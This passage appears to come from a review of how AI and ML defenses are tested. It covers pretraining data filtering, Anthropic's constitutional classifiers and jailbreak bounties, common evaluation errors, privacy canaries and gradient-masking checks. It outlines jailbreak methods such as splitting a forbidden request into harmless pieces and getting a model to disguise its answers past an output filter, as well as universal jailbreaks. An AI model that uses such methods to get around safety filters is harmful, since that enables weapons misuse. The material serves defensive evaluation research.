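Unlearning tends to leave much of the dangerous knowledge in a model's weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept the knowledge out from the start by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove dangerous biology. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, a small classifier kept some harmless documents that the keyword filter would have dropped from the final stage, and running it took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

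The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general exams. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden topics, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breakers in the same study, left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Because the filtered models never had the forbidden knowledge, an attacker has to teach it to them.

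O'Brien and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the WMDP biology test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model that knows no biology can look knowledgeable. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options. Without these changes, the filtered models would probably have seemed to know more biology than they did.

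Filtering failed when the attacker supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a model could answer from the summary of a scientific paper, and the filtered models did well when given the summary. A model with a search tool could find such text itself, though the researchers note that someone who can search for the text could also read it without the model's help. Adding circuit breakers made the models worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

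The fine-tuning result is strong but not conclusive. The designers ran the attacks themselves, used a single learning rate, and plotted the mean of four runs rather than the best one. They concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", since each attack took about 17 hours on two processors and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing time, since building the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000. Their models were also small and weak by current standards.

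### Paying people to break a filter

Constitutional classifiers are filters that Anthropic uses to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. One classifier reads the user's request, while another reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Anthropic trains both on examples that language models write from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

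Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. They reason that a novice building a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell good advice from bad, so one leaked answer would be of little use.

To test this, they offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on ten set questions. They explained the filter's design to the participants and, for most of the program, told them which of their first answers had passed and let them try again. About 183 people actively took part over two months, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

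That prototype passed the test, but a filter that refused everything would have passed too. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to use.

Scoring errors made the attacks look more successful than they were. Many of the top-scoring reports passed the grader with either a question reworded until it was nearly harmless or a very long answer that happened to include enough of the expected terms. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a bug had let up to 128 tokens through after the filter flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the deployment rather than the classifiers, though a real attacker would have received the text either way.

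They then built a more practical version, which raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system that blocked questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the project, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The automated test had not measured how long the filter would last against people who could keep adjusting their attacks.

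### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further attacks on the older design. Some testers broke a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and others got the model to disguise its answers so that a filter reading only the answer would miss them. These attacks also made the model less capable. In two examples, its accuracy on a difficult science exam fell from 74% to 49% in one and 32% in the other.

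The new design in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* judges each answer together with the request. A low-compute check of the model's activations screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. According to the paper, the system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and adds about 1% to the compute used.

The table shows the results of paid testing on four designs. A serious flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and a universal flaw is one that got it to answer all eight. The last column, calculated from the first row, shows how many serious flaws testers would have found on average if each design were as weak as the oldest.

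| Design | Attempts | Serious flaws found | Universal | Expected at the oldest design's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 13 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 10.6 |
| Two-stage filter with activation check | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.7 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last design the most robust, but testers also made the fewest attempts to break it. If it were no better than the oldest design, testers would still have found at most one serious flaw about 12% of the time, and no universal jailbreak about a third of the time. These figures assume that flaws are independent and that the testers were equally skilled. Testers spent 1,736 hours on the last design, well under half the estimate for the 2025 prototype.

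Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts against the two-stage filter in the third row, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program found several, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described an automated method that it believes was the first to succeed against constitutional classifiers. The attacker needs to see only whether the filter blocks each input. The institute also says that some safeguards now take more time and expertise to break, so the filters may be making attacks harder even though they don't prevent every one.

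### Survived, or not yet attacked hard

Adversarial training has the best evidence of surviving strong attacks. Anyone could download the network and run a white-box attack on it, and the attacks that were standard two years later lowered its measured robustness by only three points. The evidence for filtered training data is weaker because it comes from the designers' own attacks. Outsiders attacked the newest constitutional classifiers, but the earlier versions were broken only after more attempts or by better-equipped attackers.

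These evaluations had a real chance of exposing a weak defense. Sharma and colleagues defined a universal jailbreak in advance and paid people to find one, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their models for far longer than earlier attackers had. Anthropic also kept testing after its first good result. According to its February 2026 risk report, the company offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, has averaged over 100 active testers a month since May 2025, and generally runs a dedicated bounty before a significant change to the filters.

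Even a well-tested filter protects only the conversations it screens. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) covers a later risk report from the company. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use kept the filters from blocking anything on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on Claude. The setting also turned off logging, so nobody saw the flagged conversations at the time. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and the model marked 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing.

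## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists sixteen of the errors described so far. A "warning" is a sign the testers could have noticed at the time without inventing a new attack.

| Test | What went wrong | Who ran it | Warning | The defense looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Weak attack in place of a missing gradient | Designers | They knew the gradient was unusable | Stronger |
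| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps, and too small | Designers | None | Stronger |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Loss did not track success | Designers | None | Stronger |
| SABRE | Attack swapped a good gradient for a worse one | Designers | 93% accuracy where about 11% is the maximum | Stronger |
| Adversarial training, as SABRE's rival | Poor implementation | SABRE's designers | 70% attack success where others had found 11% | Weaker |
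| Stochastic activation pruning, 2018 retest | Faulty copy of the defense | Critics | The copy needed twice as many neurons | Weaker |
| Diffusion-based cleaning | Faulty gradient code, partly from a shared library | Several teams | None | Stronger |
| RMU | Search string placed where it could not help | Designers | 29 of 32 layers unchanged | Stronger |
| RepNoise | One fixed order of training examples | Designers | Identical results on every run | Stronger |
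| TAR | A library replaced the random seeds | Designers | LoRA attacks worked in their own tests | Stronger |
| Circuit breakers | Badly tuned embedding attack | Designers | An attack without limits failed over 80% of the time | Stronger |
| Agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reused old attacks | CAISI, before it wrote new ones | None | Stronger |
| GCG against Llama 2 | Target phrase lacked an invisible space | Researchers reusing the attack | None | Stronger |
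| Scots Gaelic jailbreak | Useless answers counted as successes | Attack's developers | The full answers were mostly empty or incoherent | Weaker |
| OpenAI's o1 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge erred more on one model | OpenAI researchers | Human ratings disagreed | Weaker, especially the rival |
| AISI's company network | Router gave the attacker a head start | UK government | Unknown | Weaker |

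Eleven errors in the table made a defense look stronger, and five made one look weaker. That ratio is weak evidence about evaluations in general, because most of these cases come from critics who were looking for overstated claims. Where the errors occurred is more informative. All eleven that made a defense look stronger occurred in the search for attacks, while the other five occurred in scoring, or in building or setting up the target.

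### Four explanations

Mistakes in the search for attacks can only cause attacks to be missed, so they should make defenses look stronger no matter who runs the test. Mistakes in scoring and set-up could make defenses look stronger or weaker.

If people stop checking once they get a result they like, we would expect errors to favor whoever ran the test, and warnings to be ignored mainly when the result was welcome. We would expect testers with nothing to gain to make errors in both directions.

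Reviewers' preference for high scores could produce much the same pattern even if everyone checked equally carefully. If so, unpublished tests should contain many mistakes that make defenses look weaker than they are.

Finally, researchers who break defenses may choose weak ones. This wouldn't affect any individual evaluation, but it would make the failure rate higher among retested defenses than among all defenses.

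### Errors that nobody wanted

The best evidence for the search explanation comes from testers who didn't benefit from their mistakes. A jailbreak researcher who leaves out Llama 2's invisible space makes his own attack look worse. CAISI had no defense to promote, yet the old attacks it started with were far too weak. Diamant and colleagues were testing other people's unlearning methods when they recovered much less from RMU than Łucki and colleagues had two years earlier.

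Bugs in shared tools are useful evidence because the people who wrote the tools had no stake in the defenses others later tested with them. The library that stored a diffusion model's time steps in the wrong format made cleaning defenses look stronger. Some shared attack programs make defenses look weaker because they allow inputs that no user could type, but in the tests by Beyer and colleagues this had a far smaller effect than the missing space.

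These cases don't rule out wishful thinking. A shared bug may survive because the people who notice its effects are pleased with them, while a team whose attack unexpectedly fails has a reason to look for the cause. The search explanation can't account for exaggerated jailbreaks or the impossible numbers in the SABRE paper.

### Errors that pleased the tester

Ten of the sixteen errors came with a warning, and all ten favored the people who ran the test. These include the faulty retest of stochastic activation pruning, which favored the critics, and the badly implemented rival, which made SABRE look better. Among the five errors without a warning, one hurt the people who made it and another favored nobody.

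We would expect this pattern if people investigate odd results mainly when they dislike them. But warnings are easier to see in hindsight. For example, RMU left 29 layers unchanged, which is a hint at most. Publication bias could also explain the pattern, since a designer who misses a warning about a bad score may never publish.

Search errors already tend to favor the defense, and selective checking can strengthen that tendency. Suppose 90% of search mistakes favor the defense, but only 20% of a lenient judge's mistakes do. Testers then find and fix 80% of the mistakes that make the defense look weaker, but only 20% of those that make it look stronger. The table gives the share of mistakes that favor the defense. All numbers are invented.

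| Kind of mistake | Before checking | After a defense's designer checks | After an attack's developer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 90% | 97% | 69% |
| Scoring, with a lenient judge | 20% | 50% | 6% |

Under these assumptions, most of the search mistakes that attack developers leave in their work still favor the defense, as the missing space did, while nearly all their remaining scoring mistakes favor the attack, as in the Scots Gaelic case. Exaggerated jailbreaks are therefore evidence against *every* error favoring the defense, but they are compatible with search mistakes favoring it heavily.

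### Recording errors in other sciences

These causes are hard to separate in AI cases, because the people running the attacks often hope they will fail. A typing mistake doesn't inherently favor any result, so if typing mistakes in other sciences tend to favor what researchers hope to find, the cause must be how people check or publish their work.

In *People studying people*, a book about bias in research on human behavior, Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997) describe a small count of recording errors that one of them made. The errors he could detect favored the researchers' hypotheses more often than chance would predict. Rosnow and Rosenthal stress that he used experiments that happened to be at hand, not a random sample, and they make no wider claim.

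Software later made much larger counts possible. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used a program called statcheck to check 258,105 p-values from eight journals. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, and they usually hope for a significant result. Psychology papers normally print the numbers needed to calculate the p-value, so the program can recalculate it.

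About 9.7% of the p-values didn't match the other numbers, and 1.4% were wrong enough to change whether the result was significant. These serious errors affected 1.56% of the results reported as significant and 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant.

The error rates among results reported as significant and those reported as nonsignificant differ by a factor of only 1.6, and they are a fairer comparison than the raw counts. The journal totals imply about 3,100 results wrongly reported as significant and about 500 wrongly reported as nonsignificant, but nearly four fifths of all the reported results were significant, so careless typing would affect more of them. Typing 1.203 instead of 12.03 for a test statistic, for example, can make a correct p-value look wrong.

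Nuijten and colleagues offer three possible causes for the lean toward significance. Researchers may deliberately round p-values down, they may fail to double-check results they expected, or journals may publish accidental significance more readily than accidental nonsignificance. The data can't show which is right. Most of the errors changed no conclusion, which suggests that most were accidents. The program can't identify which result the researchers wanted, it misses most results in tables, and it found only about two thirds of the results in a comparison with a hand count.

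An earlier study by Marjan Bakker and Jelte Wicherts, quoted in the blog post *More bad news* (2011), found at least one wrong statistical conclusion in around 15% of articles. (Wicherts also worked on the statcheck study.) The errors often matched what the researchers expected. When Bakker and Wicherts asked the researchers behind articles with errors for their raw data, only 24% shared it. Machine learning has the same problem when designers don't release their code.

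Judging by psychology, selective checking and publication create a real but modest bias. The much stronger bias in the search errors above probably comes more from the one-sided nature of searching, though critics' choice of cases must explain some of it.

The physicist Richard Feynman described a different kind of selective checking in a 1974 graduation speech, *Cargo Cult Science*. Robert Millikan had measured the charge of the electron and got a slightly low value, mainly because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. The American Institute of Physics puts his error at only 0.5%. According to Feynman, later measurements rose only gradually because physicists looked harder for mistakes when their value was far above Millikan's than when it was close to his.

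Feynman gave no figures in that passage, and the real history was less gradual. By the mid-1930s, X-ray measurements had given a value about 0.7% different from Millikan's, and physicists had traced the discrepancy to the viscosity of air.

The physicists in his story trusted a respected number even though they had no product to defend. This suggests that even a neutral tester may stop looking for better attacks once the result agrees with the published one.

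### Lucky scores and weak targets

RepNoise comes closest to showing how lucky results get published, because its good scores depended on a lucky order of training examples. A team with an unlucky order might have abandoned the same defense or tested it again. Testing directly whether lucky results are more likely to be published would require designers' unpublished results, which none of the retests includes.

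The evidence on whether critics choose weak targets is mixed. SABRE was an obvious target because one of its reported results was impossible, and Nasr and colleagues left out some guardrails that their attack was bound to fail against. But Tramèr and colleagues included asymmetrical adversarial training because it looked strong, and Athalye and colleagues tested nearly every eligible defense from one conference and still broke most of them.

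Critics who try and fail to break a defense may have nothing to publish, so the failure rates in published retests are probably higher than the rate for all defenses. Nobody knows how much higher, and this bias doesn't excuse the errors that critics did find.

### A privacy test that can hide a victim

Evaluations of privacy defenses show another kind of error, which would remain even if testers had a perfect attack and no stake in the result. Models can memorize parts of their training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in that data, which could reveal, for example, that someone was a patient at a certain clinic. Researchers often report the share of training records the attacker correctly identifies while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of the records that weren't used for training.

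Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, invented a "name and shame" defense to show what this measure misses. It announces whether one particular person's record is in the data and reveals nothing else, so that person has no privacy and everyone else has complete privacy. If the test uses n records, then for any attack

share of members identified ≤ share of non-members wrongly named + 1/n.

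With 50,000 records, the last term is 0.002 percentage points, so the defense gets an almost perfect score, and adding more people to the test improves the score further. A stronger attack wouldn't help, because the problem is the averaging. TAR's evaluation had a similar problem, but it averaged over 28 attackers, most of which failed, while this test averages over victims.

Real models also expose some records much more than others. Aerni and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 using 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the photos. The standard measure gave an attack success rate of 4%, but the rate for the most exposed photo was 99.9%. Photos with wrong labels or unusual contents, such as a boat on land, were among the most exposed.

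Few testers can train 20,000 models, so the researchers planted 500 "canaries", records designed to be about as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real ones, and trained only 64 models per defense. They retested five defenses, and attack success rates were between two and more than 50 times higher on the canaries than on randomly chosen photos.

The new test also changed which defenses looked best. One defense trains its final model only on synthetic images, not the private ones. It had looked like one of the most private of the five, but the attack identified 72.2% of its canaries, the second-worst result.

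Another defense, SELENA, came with a proof that part of its design leaks nothing about a record when someone queries it only on that record. The proof doesn't cover what the model reveals through a similar record. When the researchers planted mislabeled photos that had a duplicate, the attack identified 52.7% of them. CIFAR-10 contains mislabeled or ambiguous photos with near-duplicates, although SELENA's designers had thought such pairs unlikely in practice.

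Some of the other mistakes resemble those in earlier cases. A defense called HAMP hides the model's confidence, which limited the standard attack to 2.1%, but an attack that used only the predicted labels did almost three times as well. The original papers also compared their defenses with weak versions of DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise to protect each record. None of those versions exceeded 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a well-tuned version reached 91% and leaked less than a fifth as much as the other defenses with similar accuracy. Reaching 91% required so little noise that DP-SGD's mathematical guarantee became meaningless, so the evidence that it leaks less also comes from attacks, not a proof.

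The study used a single dataset and the researchers' own versions of the five defenses. One of these was a general training method that its inventors had not proposed as a privacy defense. Tramèr also worked on several of the other retests. But the argument about averages doesn't depend on experiments. A developer can reasonably report an average to support a claim that most people are safe, but not to support a promise of privacy to each person.

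### How much a failed attack should change one's mind

The value of a failed attack depends on how often the same attack fails against *weak* defenses. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a defense is sound, and let m be the share of weak defenses the attack misses. If the attack never succeeds against a sound defense, then by Bayes' rule

P(sound, given that the attack failed) = p / [p + (1 − p) × m].

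Suppose p is 10%. A poor attack that misses 70% of weak defenses gives

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 14%,

so its failure is almost worthless as evidence. A good attack that misses only 5% gives

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%.

Selective publication can make most published claims wrong even when every team reports its result honestly. With the same numbers, 10 of 100 defenses are sound and 90 are weak. The poor attack fails against all 10 sound defenses and 63 of the weak ones. If journals publish only those 73 results, 86% of the published claims will be wrong. With the good attack, about 31% will be wrong.

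Running more attacks helps if they fail for different reasons. Ten independent attacks that each miss 70% of weak defenses will all miss a given weak defense only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If all ten fail, the probability that the defense is sound rises to about 80%. But if all ten follow the same misleading gradient, they will fail together, and the probability will stay near 14%. Most of TAR's attackers were variations on one method, so their failures were far from independent.

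The starting figure of 10% is an assumption, and a reader who thinks critics pick weak targets might choose a higher one. If it is 50%, the probability that the defense is sound rises to 59% when the poor attack fails and to 95% when the good one fails. The calculation also treats every defense as either sound or weak, but some fall in between, such as ME-Net, which kept 32% accuracy against a claimed 50%.

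### Do language models make this worse?

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a 2026 conference position paper by Rando and colleagues, argues that the security problems of language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of image classifiers, which researchers still haven't solved after a decade.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an attack. If a user pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces harmful output but reveals no new weakness. It has also become harder to tell what counts as a privacy violation, since a model may know the plot of *Harry Potter* from Wikipedia and reviews without having trained on the book. Testers could measure a record's effect on a small classifier by retraining it without that record, but retraining a large language model to test one text would cost far too much. The canary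 method, which needs 64 models per defense, is impractical for the same reason.

Automated judges add an error that favors the defense. Rando and colleagues warn that a defense may use a filter similar to the judge that scores it. Suppose an attack gets a harmful answer every time, and the filter and the judge both miss the same 30% of those answers. The filter blocks the other 70%, and the judge labels the answers that get through as harmless, so the reported attack success rate is 0% when the true rate is 30%.

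The three difficulties should affect errors differently. When attacks are harder to find, a larger share of tests will overstate how well defenses work. When results are harder to score, a defense can look stronger or weaker than it is, as happened with the jailbreak judges. When researchers can't agree on what counts as harm, a retest may not settle who was right.

These difficulties affect some problems more than others. In a prompt-injection test, an agent either sends the attacker's email or doesn't, and Rando and colleagues accept that testers can often measure such goals directly. Anthropic made the vague idea of a harmful answer easier to test by setting its questions in advance. Searching for attacks may also be getting easier, since GPT-Red has outperformed human contestants at finding prompt injections.

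Some researchers think that preventing jailbreaks may be simpler than defending image classifiers, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to recognize a cat in some pictures and not in others. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless ones, so developers still have to decide which combinations of answers are dangerous.

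The paper's title claims more than its argument supports. If researchers can't measure robustness reliably, they can't show either that defenses have improved or that they haven't. In the text, Rando and colleagues more carefully say that worst-case security has barely improved. Successful attacks are good evidence that the models can still be broken, but they don't show whether breaking one now takes an hour or a month. That difference matters to any company whose attackers have limited time.

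## Tests that tell a failed attack from a strong defense

A failed attack is poor evidence that a defense is strong if the same attack would also have failed against most weak defenses. Testers rarely know how many weak defenses an attack would fail to break, but researchers have proposed several ways to find out, nearly all for image classifiers.

### Five warning signs

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest gradient masking, in which the gradient misleads an attack even though successful attacks exist. All five rest on the same argument. If one attacker can do everything another can and more, the first attacker's best attack must work at least as well. When a tester finds that the stronger attacker does worse, that attacker's search has missed a better attack.

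1. One-step attacks beat repeated ones. An attack that takes many steps can correct its course after each one, so it should do better than a single step. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a point where every small change lowers the loss, although higher points exist further away.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker could ignore the gradient and copy the black-box attack. If he does worse by using the gradient, the gradient is leading him astray.
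3. Unlimited changes don't succeed every time. An attacker who may change anything can replace the cat with a dog.
4. Random search wins. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit. If one of them fools the classifier and the gradient attack found nothing, the gradient attack needs work.
5. Larger changes don't help. An attacker who may change each pixel by 8 brightness levels may also change it by only 4, so a higher limit can't make the best attack worse. In practice it should make the attack much more successful.

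The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues turns these signs into routine checks, which would have caught SABRE's impossible accuracy on gray squares. Under the checklist, testers should also double the number of attack steps and see whether more attacks succeed. If a defense uses randomness, they should fix it at one value, which ought to make the attack succeed. They should also remove the parts meant to provide security and attack what remains. If that still looks robust, something else is interfering with the attack.

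Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient", and the first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. One reason for caution is that the warning signs only compare attacks with each other, so they can't reveal that all of the attacks are weak. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) checked for the first two signs, found neither, and concluded that its defense "does not obfuscate gradients". It reported 32.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack. Croce and Hein (2020)

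lowered that to 0.28% in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their black-box attack alone left accuracy at 33.91%, slightly above the original white-box result, so even that attack would not have shown the second sign.

Designers still check for the second sign to show that their own defenses are sound. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that black-box attacks outperform white-box ones on two rival defenses but not on the new one. This result is a good reason to distrust the rivals' scores, but it only weakly supports the new defense.

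Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense called parametric noise injection masks gradients without showing any of the five signs. The defense adds random noise inside a network, in amounts learned during training. Popovic and colleagues combined it with adversarial training on 100 classes of ImageNet photos, then ran a ten-step attack with and without averaging the gradients over the noise.

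| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy without noise | With noise, ordinary attack | With noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise appeared to raise accuracy by about 5 and 10 points, but it actually lowered it by about 3 and 6. The network is still considerably robust in the last column, presumably because of the adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues cite the defense's original paper for the clean result on the five signs but ran their attacks on networks they had trained, so the two findings come from different networks. They recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the list and warn that it may still miss some cases.

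### Planting a weakness

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack instead of the defense. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. They call this a unit test, after the small checks programmers run on parts of their code. It has four steps:

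1. Make many altered copies of a test image. Some stay well within the perturbation limit, and others go right up to it.
2. Run the original and all the copies through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original and the inner copies and another label to the copies at the limit, without a single mistake.
4. Start from the original image and run the attack that the defense's designers used.

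Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none is too weak. Since the other layers stay the same, anything in them that hinders the attack on the real defense should also hinder it in this test. Zimmermann and colleagues repeat the test for many images and require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of them.

The test is worthless if it is too easy, so testers also run a random search with about as many tries. The attack has to do much better than the random search. Testers can make the test harder by adding inner copies in step 3, or easier by adding copies at the limit.

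Defenses with a detector need two versions of the test. In one, the attack has to find an example that the detector misses, and in the other, one that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version because the detector flags almost everything or almost nothing, but it shouldn't pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses. The other two are the best evidence for the test, because nobody had yet shown their evaluations were flawed.

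In one of them, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The designers' code did not freeze the network's batch normalization layers, which rescale signals using running statistics, so the network's behavior changed during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The attack then passed the test perfectly, and the real defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. In the other case, the original attack did not target the detector and scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and cut the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

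For the other defenses, the researchers knew in advance that the evaluations were flawed and adapted the test to each one, but two flawed evaluations still passed. In one, the designers had set the attack to move away from the label the network gave instead of the correct label. If the network had already mistaken a cat for a dog, the attack could change the answer back to "cat" and make the defense look better. The test missed this because its altered network always labels the starting image correctly. In the other, random search found the planted example more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder.

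Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they broke the defenses. The breaks still count, but the failures suggest that stronger attacks exist. A bigger gap in the evidence is that all thirteen defenses turned out to be weaker than claimed, so the study can't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a strong defense.

### Watching the search

Thirteen defenses published after the 2019 checklist still had faulty evaluations. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues therefore looked for checks that a program could run. Carlini worked on both this study and the unit test. The table lists the six indicators and the suggested fixes.

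| Indicator | What sets it off | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth stand-in on the backward pass (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over the randomness |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a different image | Return the best image found |
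| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the defense | Include every part of the defense in the substitute |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with unlimited changes | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the silent-success bug in the four most popular libraries of attack code. An attack might find an image that fools the network at step 40, move back to one the network labels correctly by step 50, and then report failure. This happened on 23% of images in the original evaluation of k-Winners Take All, a defense that deliberately breaks the gradient.

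At least one indicator went off for each of the seven defenses tested, most of which had known evaluation errors. Fixing the problems lowered the defenses' accuracy under attack from 32–95% to 0–9%. No indicator went off for the two controls, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one that kept 48% accuracy. This is some evidence that the indicators don't raise false alarms, but two controls are very few.

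The 9% was for k-Winners Take All. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of a version of that defense to 0.16% with an attack designed for it, so the fixes prompted by the indicators were not enough. But two indicators were still on after the fixes, which correctly suggested that a better attack existed.

The sixth indicator also went off for six newer models that were supposed to be robust. Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable, which may be too strong. They don't report a better attack on any of the six models, and a single failure among ten test images is enough to set off this indicator, so the measured accuracies could be badly wrong or almost right.

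The first four fixes are fairly mechanical, but the last two require someone who understands the defense. An attack that triggers none of the indicators is free of these known faults, but it may have others.

### A standard set of attacks

AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020, has no settings for designers to get wrong. Two of the attacks follow the gradient and set their step size automatically. They start with large steps and halve them when fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss or when the best result has stopped improving. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four attacks fools the network.

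One of the gradient attacks also uses a new loss. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks along with 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one leads by 5 points. Then

1 − p = 1/(1 + e⁵) ≈ 0.0067.

If the network multiplies all its scores by 10, every label stays the same, but the lead becomes 50 points and 1 − p falls to about 2 × 10⁻²². Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1, so the gradient becomes zero. A network can therefore mask its gradients just by having large scores. Croce and Hein's loss avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another:

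−(z_y − highest other score) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct label and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 10 changes nothing, because the tens cancel. On one CIFAR-10 network, the attack with the usual loss left 79.67% accuracy, while an attack with the new loss left 44.50%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models that use no randomness. They measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, where the two figures were 0.03 percentage points apart. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. Nobody had to study the defenses first, so AutoAttack is an easy way to catch large errors in reported accuracy. Croce and Hein recommend it as the minimum test for a new defense but say it is not the ultimate attack.

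*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) is a public ranking of defenses tested with AutoAttack. Its entry rules exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimization loop before producing an output. AutoAttack is unreliable against these features, which are much the same as those that made gradients useless in the 2018 retest. Designers must also describe the defense in a public paper and share the trained network so that the organizers can test it. The ranking also shows the results of stronger attacks found by outsiders.

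The organizers also automated the second warning sign. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks. When they published the paper, k-Winners Take All was the only entry with this warning. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack measured 18.50%. The organizers then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points and got 7.40%, which confirmed that AutoAttack's figure was too high. Even 7.40% is far above what Tramèr and colleagues found.

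### When a standard test stops working

AutoAttack was still RobustBench's standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Designers who know which attacks they will face can, deliberately or not, build defenses that stop only those attacks.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, show how easily a defense can mask gradients. They put a small noise-removing network in front of a finished classifier and trained only the small network, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data. The small network contained no rounding, randomness or long loops, yet gradient attacks on the combined network mostly failed. A form of BPDA that got around the masking fooled the combined network almost every time.

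Black-box attacks still partly worked, so Boytsov and colleagues trained three such networks and had the system pick one at random for each query. A black-box attack compares two outputs to tell whether a change helped, but now the outputs may come from different networks. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the small networks, the system scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

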